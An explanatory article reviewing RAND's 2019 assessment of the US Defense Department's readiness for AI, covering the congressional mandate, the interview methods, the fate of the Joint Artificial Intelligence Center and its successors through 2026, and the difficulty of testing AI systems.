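# RAND's 2019 Assessment of the US Defense Department's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence

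## What Congress asked for and how RAND made the assessment

In *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019) assessed the US Department of Defense's (DoD's) "posture" for artificial intelligence (AI), meaning how well it could build or buy, test, field and sustain AI across all its work. (Since September 2025 DoD has also called itself the Department of War.) The 24 authors wrote the report for the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization that runs a federally funded center for defense studies, because Congress had ordered a study of the subject in 2018. They concluded that DoD's posture was "significantly challenged" on all six dimensions they examined. They made 11 recommendations: four strategic ones, which called for a major effort or institutional shift, and seven narrower tactical ones.

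RAND published the report on December 17, 2019. Tarraf and colleagues credited DoD with an "ambitious vision" and a "far-reaching" strategy, but said the strategy had no baselines or metrics, so nobody could tell whether it was working. Some press coverage made the report sound harsher than it was. C4ISRNET's *The Pentagon lacks a coherent vision for AI* (2019) said RAND had concluded that the military had no coherent strategy for using AI. DoD's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, called the report "a thorough and thoughtful critique" in a statement carried by MeriTalk.

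### The mandate

Congress sets defense policy each year in a National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA. The *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018) became law on August 13, 2018. Section 238 required the Secretary of Defense to coordinate DoD's work on AI and to put a senior official in charge of it. Subsection (e) gave that official one year to study past and current advances in AI, consult experts in government, universities and industry, and report to the defense committees. Congress wanted a review of the relevant technology and of DoD's "competitiveness" in it. It also wanted recommendations on how to organize the department, recruit and keep talent, benefit from research and commercial progress, set data standards, work with other agencies and change the law.

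Section 1051 of the same act created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to conduct a separate comprehensive review, according to Inside Global Tech's *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context* (2018). The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory committee to the Secretary, was also working on AI. RAND was one of several outside groups advising DoD on AI in 2019, so it is hard to trace a later reform to any one of them.

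In December 2018, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan asked RAND for an independent assessment "in the spirit of" Section 238(e). He was director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which DoD had set up that summer as its central AI office. He worded the request that way because he did not yet hold the post that the law described, though he had been given it by October 2019. At DoD's request, the deadline moved from August 13, 2019 to November 26, which gave the team an effective nine months.

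The JAIC was both the study's sponsor and one of its subjects, and it stood to gain from a finding that it needed more support. That is a reason for some caution about the report's findings on the JAIC's powers, even though one outside reviewer and three RAND colleagues checked the work.

On January 11, 2019, the study's principal investigator and other RAND staff met the congressional staffers who had drafted the section. The staffers narrowed the task to whether DoD was set up correctly to build and buy these technologies, even though a review of "competitiveness" would seem to call for a comparison with China and Russia, which the 2018 National Defense Strategy had named as DoD's main long-term competitors. Shanahan's office gave the same guidance. The staffers also wanted a framework that could later serve for other technologies. They did not want another survey of AI techniques and their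 military uses, though some "myth busting" would be welcome.

Because of this choice, RAND's verdict doesn't show whether DoD is ahead of its rivals or behind them. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021), in *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, a short summary of the study, repeated that comparison with other countries lay outside their mandate. Some in Congress did want such a comparison. In June 2019, while the study was under way, Senators Bennet and Portman (2019) submitted an amendment to the next NDAA that would have added the comparative AI capabilities of adversaries to the duties of the Section 238 official. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office absorbed the JAIC in 2022, but Section 238 remains in law. Representative Harrigan, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, has proposed rewriting it around the chief of the new office.

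### Six dimensions and the people RAND asked

The team deliberately left AI undefined. The 2019 NDAA already contained a definition in five parts and told the Secretary to produce another, and the people whom RAND interviewed did not agree on one either. Of 21 who answered the question whether DoD needed a single definition, 11 said yes, six said no and four were undecided. So Tarraf and colleagues asked how well DoD could handle, at scale, a set of technologies that fall loosely under the name. By "scaling" they meant getting past demonstrations, pilots and isolated uses to full use across the department. They broke the question into six dimensions:

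- Organization: the view from the top, including vision, strategy, money, structure and who has authority over what.
- Advancement: research, development and prototyping, together with the verification, validation, testing and evaluation (VVT&E) that should show whether a system works and is safe.
- Adoption: buying, fielding and maintaining the technology, and rewriting doctrine and procedures to make good use of it.
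- Innovation: DoD's internal culture, and its channels for bringing in outside ideas and outside people.
- Data: data as a resource, the rules for collecting and using them, and the storage, computing and networks they need.
- Talent: the people DoD needs, and how it recruits, keeps and develops them.

Five of the six dimensions could apply to almost any technology, as the staffers had wanted, and only the data dimension is specific to AI. The team combined advancement and adoption under one heading in the findings because it concluded that AI development is a cycle. Developers train a system, field it, learn from its users and train it again, potentially every few days, rather than moving in a line from laboratory to purchase to maintenance.

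Most of the evidence came from 102 interviews of about an hour each: 59 in DoD, nine elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and nine in universities. The DoD interviews covered the Secretary's office, the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, and their research laboratories. Outside government, the team interviewed people at technology companies (Amazon, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palantir), four defense contractors, two consulting firms, two hospitals and three investment banks. The team included banks because large ones use AI for purposes about as varied as DoD's, and hospitals because, like DoD, they have to make do with mismatched computer systems from many contractors.

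The team supplemented the interviews with six historical case studies: DoD's earlier experience with AI, its history with software, its build-up of a cyber workforce, the "offset strategy" of the 1970s (which sought to counter Soviet numbers with better technology), the spread of drones after 2001, and Big Safari, a small Air Force office that quickly modifies aircraft for reconnaissance. The team chose the cases by polling RAND colleagues and then judging which would be informative and feasible in the time available. It did not try to compare them with one another, and it drew modest, specific lessons. For instance, it took from the software history that DoD should avoid fixating on process and standards at the expense of delivery, and it attributed Big Safari's speed to a narrow mission and a habit of modifying what already existed.

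RAND also did a quantitative review of DoD's spending on AI, using budget data for 2019 and 2020. The review's method, findings and recommendations are in an annex that RAND did not release to the public.

### From notes to judgments

The interviewers made no recordings, hoping that people would speak more frankly. A dedicated note-taker wrote down as much as possible, and the team promised not to name or quote interviewees, or to attribute anything to them or their organizations, though it would list the organizations. The interviews produced several hundred pages of notes.

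The team sorted the interviews using Dedoose, a program for labeling passages of text. The labels, or codes, formed a tree. Its top level had a code for each of the six dimensions, one for what people meant by AI, and one for legislation. Lower-level codes distinguished what DoD was doing, what other organizations were doing, and what interviewees thought DoD should do. The main interviewer first assigned passages to the top-level codes. Each dimension had one lead, who then assigned all the detailed codes within it across every interview. Finally, the leads wrote memos on themes the codes didn't cover.

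Tarraf and colleagues remarked that because only one person coded each dimension, they did not have to worry about intercoder reliability, the degree to which two people would label the same passage the same way. Using one coder does make the labels consistent, but it doesn't show that a second reader would have seen the same things in the notes, and the team reported no test of this.

The authors used the codes only to organize the material and acknowledged that they reached their conclusions by judgment. They treated recurring themes as important, sometimes gave weight to rare ones, and rejected popular opinions they thought mistaken. For example, many interviewees equated testing AI with testing software, a view the team's own engineers rejected. DoD interviewees often agreed about the obstacles but disagreed about remedies, sometimes within the same office. This suggests that the diagnosis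 is better supported than the recommendations, for which the authors had to rely more on industry practice, the case studies and their own expertise.

Because the interviewees are anonymous, a reader cannot tell whether a complaint about the JAIC came from its own staff, a rival office or a contractor. The report attributes most themes only to "some" interviewees. Not every finding depends on the interviews, though. For example, anyone can check the published summary of DoD's 2018 AI strategy to see whether it lacks metrics, as RAND found.

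The sample also had gaps. The team left out the national laboratories, other federally funded research centers and the intelligence agencies, although the list of organizations does include the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for those agencies. The team wanted to interview more companies but was unable to. Transportation Command is the only combatant command on the list, so the commands that would fight with operational AI were not directly represented. The list also omits the Office of Operational Test and Evaluation, which RAND later named as a partner in its main recommendation on testing.

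The study had two other limits from the start. The team assumed that DoD needed to scale AI, a premise it took from the wording of Section 238 and from the Defense Innovation Board. The study could therefore identify obstacles to scaling, but not whether DoD would do better with a handful of well-chosen systems. The sponsor also excluded ethics, because the Defense Innovation Board was already drafting principles for the use of AI. In theory, DoD could have scored well on all six dimensions even if no one had asked which uses of AI were acceptable.

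### Three kinds of AI and a forecast

"Myth busting" required a way to tell which uses of AI were feasible in the near term. Tarraf and colleagues proposed four factors: how much control users have over the system's setting; how much data, computing power and communication bandwidth is available; how fast the system has to produce an answer; and how bad a failure would be, including whether one could recover from it. Two tasks that both involve finding an object in an image can differ widely on these factors. Recognizing cats in pictures from the web, at a desk in the Pentagon, was already feasible in 2019, but recognizing missile launchers from satellite imagery in real time during a battle might not have been.

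The four factors are independent in principle but tend to move together, so the team could reduce them to three overlapping categories. For each category, it roughly estimated when DoD could be using new AI at scale.

| Category | Typical conditions | RAND's examples | Use at scale, counted from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | Controlled setting, ample resources, slow pace, failures that can be repaired | Finance, personnel and health-record systems | Up to five years |
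| Mission-support AI | Between the other two | Project Maven, which helps analysts search drone video; logistics planning | Five to ten years for most uses |
| Operational AI | Hostile and uncertain setting, scarce resources, fast pace, serious consequences | Patriot and Aegis air defenses; Skyborg, an Air Force prototype | More than ten years for most uses |

Patriot and Aegis, which had been in service for decades by 2019, do not contradict the last row because the forecast concerned recent advances in machine learning, above all deep learning. In deep learning, a many-layered network learns patterns from large sets of labeled examples. Commercial products using these advances already existed for many office tasks. The team gave several reasons why the other two categories would take longer.

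Deep-learning systems were brittle and hard to adapt from one task to another, and small, deliberate changes to an input could fool them. Companies had also tuned them for commercial uses. A commercial search tool is designed for precision, the share of its results that are correct, but an analyst looking for missile launchers needs high recall, the share of all the launchers present that the software finds. A shopper loses little if a search misses a thousand good products, while a missed launcher could be a disaster. Commercial systems also tended to rely on a connection to distant data centers for retraining, which a unit in combat may not have. Nobody yet had adequate methods for testing AI where safety was at stake.

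The interviews supported the ordering. In 15 of the federal interviews, people with technical backgrounds placed enterprise AI closest to deployment and operational AI furthest away. In three, interviewees saw early opportunities in all three categories. Nobody expected operational AI to reach scale before enterprise AI. The team chose the five-year windows itself, for simplicity and because companies plan strategy that way, and called the result a rough rule of thumb.

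RAND's forecast assumed that DoD would begin adequate investment in all three categories at once, and would also pay for data, computing and testing. It applied to use at scale, so individual systems might well arrive sooner. Operational AI might advance faster in digital fields such as electronic warfare, or where a flawed system would be better than none. Enterprise AI was forecast for the near term, but using it at scale would still require DoD to change its whole culture around data.

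This caution stemmed from an episode in the 1980s. In the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, had funded AI researchers with few conditions, and the results were disappointing. When one speech-recognition program ended in 1976, the agency and the scientists disagreed about whether the systems had met their targets, because nobody had fully specified the test at the start. Under pressure from Congress and from within DoD to show military results, DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Program in 1983. DARPA promised computers that could "SEE, HEAR, TALK, PLAN, and REASON", and tried to develop the basic technology within applied projects tailored to the different armed services.

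The program greatly increased funding for AI and enlarged the pool of people who could work on it. But its technical goals were far too ambitious, and some of the applications it promised were impossible with the technology of the time. Tarraf and colleagues concluded that DoD should not try to force progress by setting schedules for putting immature technology into use. They also concluded from this history that even experts had been poor judges of which tasks would be easy, a lesson that applied equally to their own forecast. Machine translation, for example, had once looked like a straightforward programming problem. They therefore advised DoD to keep funding basic research and not to commit too early to any one technique.

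## The central AI office: RAND's case for more power and what followed

RAND's forecast assumed that someone in DoD would move AI from pilot projects into general use. In 2019 that was the JAIC's job. RAND's main finding on organization was that DoD had given the center a very large task with almost no power to carry it out.

### A large task and few powers

Patrick Shanahan, then Deputy Secretary of Defense (not the general of the same surname who later ran the center), founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in June 2018 within the office of DoD's chief information officer. He wanted it to speed up the delivery of AI, spread its use across the department and coordinate many separate efforts. Any part of DoD starting an AI project worth more than $15 million a year was to coordinate it with the JAIC.

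Tarraf and colleagues found no means of enforcing this. The JAIC had no say over another office's spending and could not halt a program that conflicted with DoD's strategy. It could keep a list of projects, but they didn't see how a list would help to scale AI. The list was also hard to make, because DoD had no agreed way to decide what counted as an AI project, and its budgets don't show AI separately when it is a small part of something larger. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized*, a report on RAND's findings, wrongly presented the $15 million as a figure on DoD's AI activity, when it was the project size at which an office had to consult the JAIC.

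The center was also short of permanent staff. At first it relied mainly on officers whom the services lent for six months at a time, and the staff RAND interviewed expected 70 percent turnover. DoD had approved 75 posts for fiscal 2020, 59 of them civilian, and planned to keep the next group of officers for a year. Many people applied for the policy jobs, but few applied for the technical ones.

The JAIC's funding was growing, from an initial $93 million to a requested $268 million for 2020, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon lacks tools, support to scale AI, says RAND report*. Tarraf and colleagues said they had no basis for judging whether such sums were enough. They worried about how long the money would last, because they couldn't establish whether the JAIC could submit its own request in DoD's five-year budget plan. One person in industry told them that DoD was sending a confusing message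 by calling the JAIC the face of its AI work while giving it no authority over budgets in a department where money is power.

People inside DoD had very different ideas of what the JAIC was for. Some wanted a library of best practices, others a specialist office for one job such as testing standards, and others an agency reporting directly to the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary. Tarraf and colleagues thought they disagreed because DoD itself had not decided, rather than because of poor publicity. The JAIC had no five-year plan, and "scale AI" was too vague a goal to base one on.

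DoD's 2018 AI strategy lacked the baselines and metrics needed to measure progress. A metric is the quantity an organization chooses to track, and a baseline is its value before a change. Suppose the Army buys software that predicts when helicopter parts will wear out, and a year later each helicopter spends 30 days in unplanned repair. If the figure was 45 before the purchase, the software may be helping, but if it was already 30, the Army has little evidence of a benefit. If nobody recorded the earlier figure, the Army can't tell whether the software helps, however many helicopters carry it.

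The Army and the Air Force had also published AI strategies without metrics, and their priorities differed, with the Army concentrating on combat uses and the Air Force on data, infrastructure and skills. A brigadier general led the Army's AI task force, while a captain co-led the Air Force's team. RAND took this as a sign that the Air Force was not seriously trying to centralize.

### What RAND proposed

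RAND's first strategic recommendation, S-1, was that DoD should match the authority and resources of its AI offices to the mission of scaling AI. Tarraf and colleagues gave two options. Option 1 would give the JAIC power over the services' AI budgets and staff, which would probably need the support of Congress. Option 2 would work within existing rules. The JAIC's director would chair a council with one AI leader from each service, and each service would set up or strengthen its own central AI office, with enough authority to coordinate and invest.

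If the Navy and the Air Force were both paying for much the same software, for example, a JAIC with Option 1 powers could redirect the money itself. Under Option 2, its director could only raise the matter in the council and then ask the Deputy Secretary, who has authority over the services, to settle it. For that reason, RAND wanted the director, under either option, to appear at least once a year before the Deputy's Management Action Group, where DoD's top civilian and military leaders discuss money and policy.

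RAND also allowed for a more modest arrangement, in which the JAIC would set policy and standards and develop centers of excellence. It expected this to produce useful but slower progress and doubted it would be enough.

Four tactical recommendations went with S-1:

- T-1: the JAIC should write a five-year road map with baselines, metrics and one-year goals.
- T-2: each service's central AI office should do the same.
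- T-3: the JAIC and its partners should review all of DoD's AI investments once or twice a year, looking for gaps and for activities to redirect.
- T-4: the JAIC should hold a regular technical workshop where the people running AI programs could compare what had worked and what had failed.

Tarraf and colleagues suggested that the first road map concentrate on enterprise AI and on the data, computing and habits that every other use would need. They admitted this was less exciting than AI for combat but thought it more likely to succeed.

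### How strong was the argument?

RAND's case for a strong central AI office drew largely on the experience of companies. Industry interviewees said that senior leaders had typically ordered the change, set up a central team and committed money to it for years. One said that centralizing at the outset had been key and that decentralizing too early would probably have done harm.

This evidence is only suggestive. Some of the companies had AI work scattered across their divisions before they created a central team, so centralization did not always come first. When RAND asked how such efforts fail, the answers included a lack of vision, isolated "pet projects", too little spending on infrastructure, and treating AI as a one-time project. None of these is the fault RAND found in DoD, a central team with too little authority.

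The comparison with a company also has limits. A chief executive can give orders to a division, but the services control most of their own budgets and programs. A recent reform by Congress, which took effect in February 2018, had abolished the single under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, split the work between two new posts and returned much of the authority over buying to the services. Tarraf and colleagues offered Option 2 because they acknowledged that DoD was more like a large conglomerate than a single firm and that Option 1 ran against this reform.

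Some DoD researchers who would have had to work with a stronger center were wary of it. They told the team that they coordinated mainly through personal contacts. They were open to something more formal, but warned that it would fail if leaders simply imposed it or if research and development decisions became centralized. Their objection is weaker against a center that spreads finished tools than against one that chooses research, but it still counts against giving one office control over all AI money. Option 2 is more consistent with their concerns.

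The JAIC sponsored the study, and its director of strategic engagement and policy, Mark Beall, was the action officer. Breaking Defense called the recommendation of a stronger JAIC unsurprising and said that RAND, though highly respected for independent research, was not known for challenging the premises of DoD's questions. The outside reviewer, Frank Kendall, had until 2017 held the acquisition post that Congress then abolished. He knew the subject thoroughly but was not an obvious skeptic of central authority.

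However, several findings were unwelcome to the sponsor. RAND criticized the JAIC's lack of a plan and warned that its "mission initiatives", early projects in areas such as maintenance and disaster relief, could end up as no more than a collection of projects. It also suggested reviewing the center's performance after the first five years. The center clearly lacked authority, since Patrick Shanahan's founding memo only "highly encouraged" other offices to collaborate. Sponsorship matters more for RAND's choice of remedy. If a center's mission is too big for its powers, DoD can expand the powers or shrink the mission, and RAND treated the smaller mission only as a fallback.

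Deasy, who oversaw the JAIC as chief information officer, did not commit to any of the recommendations. He told MeriTalk that he would consider the report alongside recent work by the National Security Commission on AI and the Defense Innovation Board. Arlo Abrahamson, a JAIC spokesperson, said DoD and Congress had already reached some of the same conclusions. Both remarks make it harder to credit RAND with what followed.

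### New powers from Congress

A year later, Congress required the JAIC's director to report to the Deputy Secretary "without intervening authority" in Section 232 of the *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021). Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* confirms that this took the center out of Deasy's office. The requirement ran for two years, and the Deputy Secretary could extend it by notifying Congress. The same section repealed the study mandate that had led to RAND's report.

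C4ISRNET's *Congress wants to boost the prominence of Pentagon’s AI center* (2020) noted that the JAIC had never had acquisition authority. In Section 808, *Acquisition Authority of the Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*, Congress also told the Secretary to delegate an agency head's purchasing powers to the director. The bill capped the spending at $75 million.

These changes moved in the direction RAND had recommended but differed from its proposals. The direct reporting line went further than the yearly hearing RAND had proposed before the Deputy Secretary's forum. But the buying authority covered only the JAIC's own activities and gave the director no control over the services' spending, which was the main element of Option 1.

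Other provisions come closer to RAND's advice, though the law does not credit RAND for them. Section 232 required the Secretary to assign AI responsibilities to at least one official in each military department, a weak version of the service offices in Option 2. Section 234 directed DoD to find at least five uses for existing AI in management work such as personnel, audit and finance, which matches RAND's advice to begin with enterprise AI. Congress also wanted to know what became of officers who had served at the JAIC, and whether serving there had hurt their careers.

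### The JAIC becomes the CDAO

The JAIC did not last long in its new position. On December 8, 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks created the post of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), whose office, also called the CDAO, absorbed the center in 2022. Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) dates the JAIC's removal from the chief information officer's control to Hicks's memo, although Congress had ordered it eleven months earlier. Hicks based the new office's reporting line on the amended Section 238, not on RAND's report.

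RAND wanted to strengthen the JAIC and expected its central role to last ten years or more, ending only when AI had spread so widely that nobody needed a central office. DoD closed it in under four years for a different reason, to combine AI with data and digital services in a larger office. The JAIC's function survived the closure and for a time had more standing than before.

The confusion over roles also continued. In her *Memorandum on Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer*, Hicks gave the new office until June 1, 2022 to review its roles and write them into a charter, a deadline it missed by more than two years. In November 2024 the DoD Inspector General reported that the charter and the implementation plan were both still drafts in June 2024, and that people elsewhere in DoD did not clearly know what the office was responsible for, much as RAND had heard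 about the JAIC in 2019.

DoD's AI strategies were a weak point throughout. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that DoD improve these strategies and how it compiled its inventory of AI projects. Without a reliable inventory, DoD could not carry out the investment reviews in T-3. DoD published a new AI adoption strategy in 2023, but the Inspector General found the plan for carrying it out still unfinished four and a half years after RAND had asked for a road map. The criticism seems to have had some effect. David Edwards, of the Inspector General's office, told Federal News Network that the CDAO supplied an implementation plan in its formal reply. According to Maher (2024), in *CDAO releases charter on AI policy and strategy*, the charter followed within a week of the Inspector General's report.

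The charter, *DoD Directive 5105.89 Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), shows how much authority the central office had at its height. The CDAO could set department-wide policy on data and AI, and kept the buying powers that Congress had given the JAIC. The officer also chaired a CDAO Council to settle problems in adopting AI. The council was much like the one in Option 2, though DoD did not attribute the idea to RAND. The office was to run demonstrations with the services and the combatant commands that would "measure, assess, and drive progress".

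The CDAO had almost no power over the budgets of other parts of DoD. The chief information officer certifies their technology budgets, and the CDAO only "informs" that decision. The charter does not provide for stopping a service's AI program or moving its funds, and it does not require a regular review of all AI spending. Five years after RAND's report, DoD had built something between Option 2 and the modest fallback.

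### Under the research chief

On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg put the CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Feinberg's memo gave Michael "authority, direction, and control" over the office, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise*. Michael had 60 days to produce an AI strategy, three months to propose changes to the charter, and 120 days to recommend what to do with the CDAO's two main data systems, Advana and the Maven Smart System. The reporting line that Congress created in 2021 had expired by then, unless a Deputy Secretary had extended it.

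The Congressional Research Service described the move as "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, by then retired, agreed, telling Breaking Defense that "the message to the force is loud and clear: This isn't a priority" (*Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’*, 2025). Michael Horowitz, a former DoD policy official, thought the change could work only if AI had already spread so far in the services that they no longer needed a powerful central office. That condition is close to RAND's own test for when a center has finished its work, and both men doubted that DoD had met it.

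DoD believed that a single chain of command from laboratory to battlefield would speed things up. CDAO (2025) presented the move as a step toward an "AI-first" department. An unnamed former official saw some merit in making AI part of normal business, since every service now had its own AI organization. But the official worried that a research office was the wrong place to manage rapid, wide deployment. The JAIC's founding memo had separated the two roles, assigning the research under secretary to promote new technology and the JAIC to get AI into use.

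RAND's evidence does not settle the dispute. Some of its industry interviewees believed that a central AI team should report directly to the chief executive, while others thought the leader's vision mattered more than their place in the hierarchy. DoD's own experience favors direct access. Senior officials reportedly felt that answering to the research under secretary had "impeded" the influence of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology. In the 2024 NDAA, Congress ordered the unit's director to report to the Secretary, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that lawmakers might do the same for the CDAO. But Secretary Pete Hegseth has since placed the innovation unit, too, in a group led by Michael, according to the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*.

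Hegseth issued a new AI strategy in January 2026. It has seven priority projects, each with one accountable leader and a tight schedule. These commitments are easier to check than anything in the 2018 strategy, and they answer part of RAND's complaint. But deadlines show only whether projects finish on time. RAND wanted to know whether DoD as a whole was using more AI and doing its work better as a result, which would still require a baseline to measure.

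In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, and on November 13 the office was renamed again, from the CDAO to the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), a repost of the announcement, describes the office's job as putting AI tools in the hands of troops "at speed and scale", roughly the mission the JAIC had. Existing programs and partnerships were to continue.

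Vincent (2026) found in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's new website listed only two officials, its head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy. An anonymous source told her that several senior posts were vacant. DoD spokespeople would not describe the office's current structure or confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, its main AI program for command and intelligence.

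## Testing AI systems, and the link to responsible AI policy

DoD uses verification, validation, testing and evaluation (VVT&E) to decide when an AI system is fit to use. Designers use verification and validation to check that they have built the system correctly and that it does what is needed. Managers use testing and evaluation to judge whether it meets its requirements, and the results give the people who will operate it some reason to trust it.

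Tarraf and colleagues concluded that verification, validation, testing, and evaluation of AI was "nowhere close" to ensuring performance and safety, particularly for systems whose failure could cost lives. They didn't blame DoD, since companies and universities had no solution either. But DoD depends heavily on safety-critical systems, so it had more reason than most to look for one.

### Why existing methods fell short

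Deep learning was brittle. A system could recognize nearly every vehicle in its developers' test images and still fail on a slightly different picture, so a high laboratory score was weak evidence of how it would perform on a battlefield. An enemy could also alter the picture deliberately. All eight federal interviewees whom RAND asked about such adversarial attacks called them a serious problem with no clear technical solution. One worried less about attacks that steer a system toward a chosen wrong answer than about attacks that merely confuse it, so that neither the operator nor the attacker can predict what it will do.

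Engineers had two main ways of verifying safety-critical control systems, and neither worked well for AI. They could try to prove mathematically that a system will never enter a dangerous state, but such proofs become unmanageable as the system grows. Or they could run many simulations, which work for larger systems, but there is little theory to show how much confidence the results deserve. Both methods also rely on a simplified model of the world, and running more simulated flights won't reveal the effects of anything the model leaves out, such as dust on the lens.

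Machine learning adds the problem of training data. Programmers write the learning procedure, but much of the system's behavior comes from the examples they feed it. If those examples include mislabeled trucks, or no trucks in snow, the system can fail even when its code is correct. Tarraf and colleagues therefore objected when interviewees equated AI testing with software testing. They considered software testing, itself an unsolved problem for large and frequently updated programs, only a small part of the job. They also acknowledged that nobody yet knew exactly what "verifying" a data set should involve.

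Retraining makes testing even harder because it changes a system's behavior, so the old test results no longer describe the system in use. Two federal interviewees pointed out that testers would have to repeat their work each time. Some systems need retraining every few days or even hours, so a test campaign that lasts months is too slow. RAND was describing systems that learn only between versions. Systems that keep learning while in use would be harder still to test, but RAND set them aside as a distant prospect.

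Several people in industry proposed monitoring systems in operation as a practical alternative. Tarraf and colleagues replied that this works only if the operators can detect a fault early enough, the consequences are manageable, and they can do without the system while it is offline. An online shop usually meets all three conditions. If its recommendations go wrong, staff notice the fall in sales, lose some money and return to last week's version. A warship under missile attack may meet none, because the crew has seconds to notice an error, the error may destroy a friendly aircraft, and switching the system off leaves the ship undefended.

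The interviews strongly supported RAND's diagnosis. In 16 federal interviews, people with technical backgrounds said the field lacked reliable methods for verification, validation, testing and evaluation (VVT&E). Five of the seven technical academics raised the same concern about machine learning. Only one federal interviewee thought DoD should take more risks with AI whose safety nobody could guarantee. Another suspected that the big AI companies had better methods and kept them private, but industry interviewees also described the problem as unsolved. RAND didn't report how many technical people it had asked in the federal interviews, so the 16 can't be converted to a percentage. Even so, the agreement among government, industry and universities makes this one of the better-supported findings in the report.

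### What a test should measure

Even a well-run test can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. RAND gave the example of searching for missile launchers, where an analyst needs high recall more than high precision. The following numbers are invented. Suppose the images contain 100 launchers, and DoD tries two systems on them.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Objects flagged | 60 | 300 |
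| Real launchers among them | 57 | 95 |
| False alarms | 3 | 205 |
| Launchers missed | 43 | 5 |
| Precision | 57/60 = 95% | 95/300 = about 32% |
| Recall | 57/100 = 57% | 95/100 = 95% |

An analyst with time to examine 300 objects would find more launchers with System B, even though System A looks far more accurate to anyone who checks only its flags. She can discard System B's false alarms and finish with 95 launchers instead of 57. With System A, she would have to search all the images herself to find the other 43. Using System B means examining 240 more objects to find 38 more launchers, or about six extra checks for each.

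Which system is better depends on how it will be used. An analyst who can examine only 60 objects before a decision is due may do better with System A. If nobody checks the flags before a weapon fires, each of System B's 205 false alarms becomes a wrong target. DoD therefore can't choose the measure or the passing score until it knows who will use the system and how.

It also has to settle these matters before the test, as DARPA's speech-recognition program showed in the 1970s. The agency had paid for five years of work on computers that could understand a large vocabulary from any speaker, and the researchers expected five more. They demonstrated three finished systems, but because the test had not been fully specified, people disputed whether the systems had succeeded.

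Without clear criteria for success, a system's builders and its sponsor can reasonably disagree about whether it succeeded. The builders might call it a success because it understands most sentences when a cooperative speaker in a quiet room chooses them from a fixed list, while the sponsor had expected it to understand ordinary conversation. Tarraf and colleagues counted poorly specified criteria among the causes of the disappointment that led to years of reduced AI funding.

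### What RAND recommended and what DoD did

RAND's second strategic recommendation, S-2, called for DoD to work with industry and universities to advance both the science and the practice of verification, validation, testing and evaluation (VVT&E) for AI. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) would coordinate the effort with the offices for research, acquisition and operational testing, and keep Congress informed. DARPA and the services' laboratories would work on the theory, the JAIC would set guidelines for DoD, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop national standards. Ideally the theory would have come first, but DoD was already fielding AI, so Tarraf and colleagues wanted interim guidelines while the science matured.

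Tactical recommendation T-5 called for every funded AI project to have a budget for VVT&E, including any test facilities it critically needed. RAND meant this to make developers think about testing from the beginning. The recommendation set no minimum, so a project could comply with a token sum.

DoD was slow to produce guidance. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic trials of major weapons, issued a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. The research and engineering office issued a guidebook on testing during development in February 2025. Both fit the call for practical guidelines in S-2, but RAND was not alone in making it. In 2023 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force*.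 They found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing such systems and recommended that it put a senior leader in charge of the problem.

In May 2025, three months after the guidebook appeared, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the operational test office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office had taken on redundant work. The cut, which was not aimed at AI, weakened one of the offices RAND had wanted the JAIC to work with on testing, just as demand for AI testing was growing.

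Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 put more pressure on testers. The Department of War (2026) directed that troops should have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. It also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where DoD must eliminate "blockers". The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth saw test rules as obstacles, though the directive could also mean removing obstacles to testing. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in statute, including much of DoD's own test guidance.

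DoD's target of installing each new commercial model within 30 days worsens the problem that RAND saw with retraining, because a new model may behave differently from its predecessor in ways its supplier hasn't noticed. The scale of the problem is also larger. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), DoD announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks.

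President Trump took a somewhat different approach on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He ordered "rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification across the national security agencies. DoD and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard test methods for review, and officials were to plan an AI test range if Congress provided the money. The memorandum does not mention RAND, but its definitions address many of the same issues. It defines a "robust" system as one that, unlike a brittle one, maintains its performance even outside its intended conditions, and "controllability" as the ability to monitor and correct a system.

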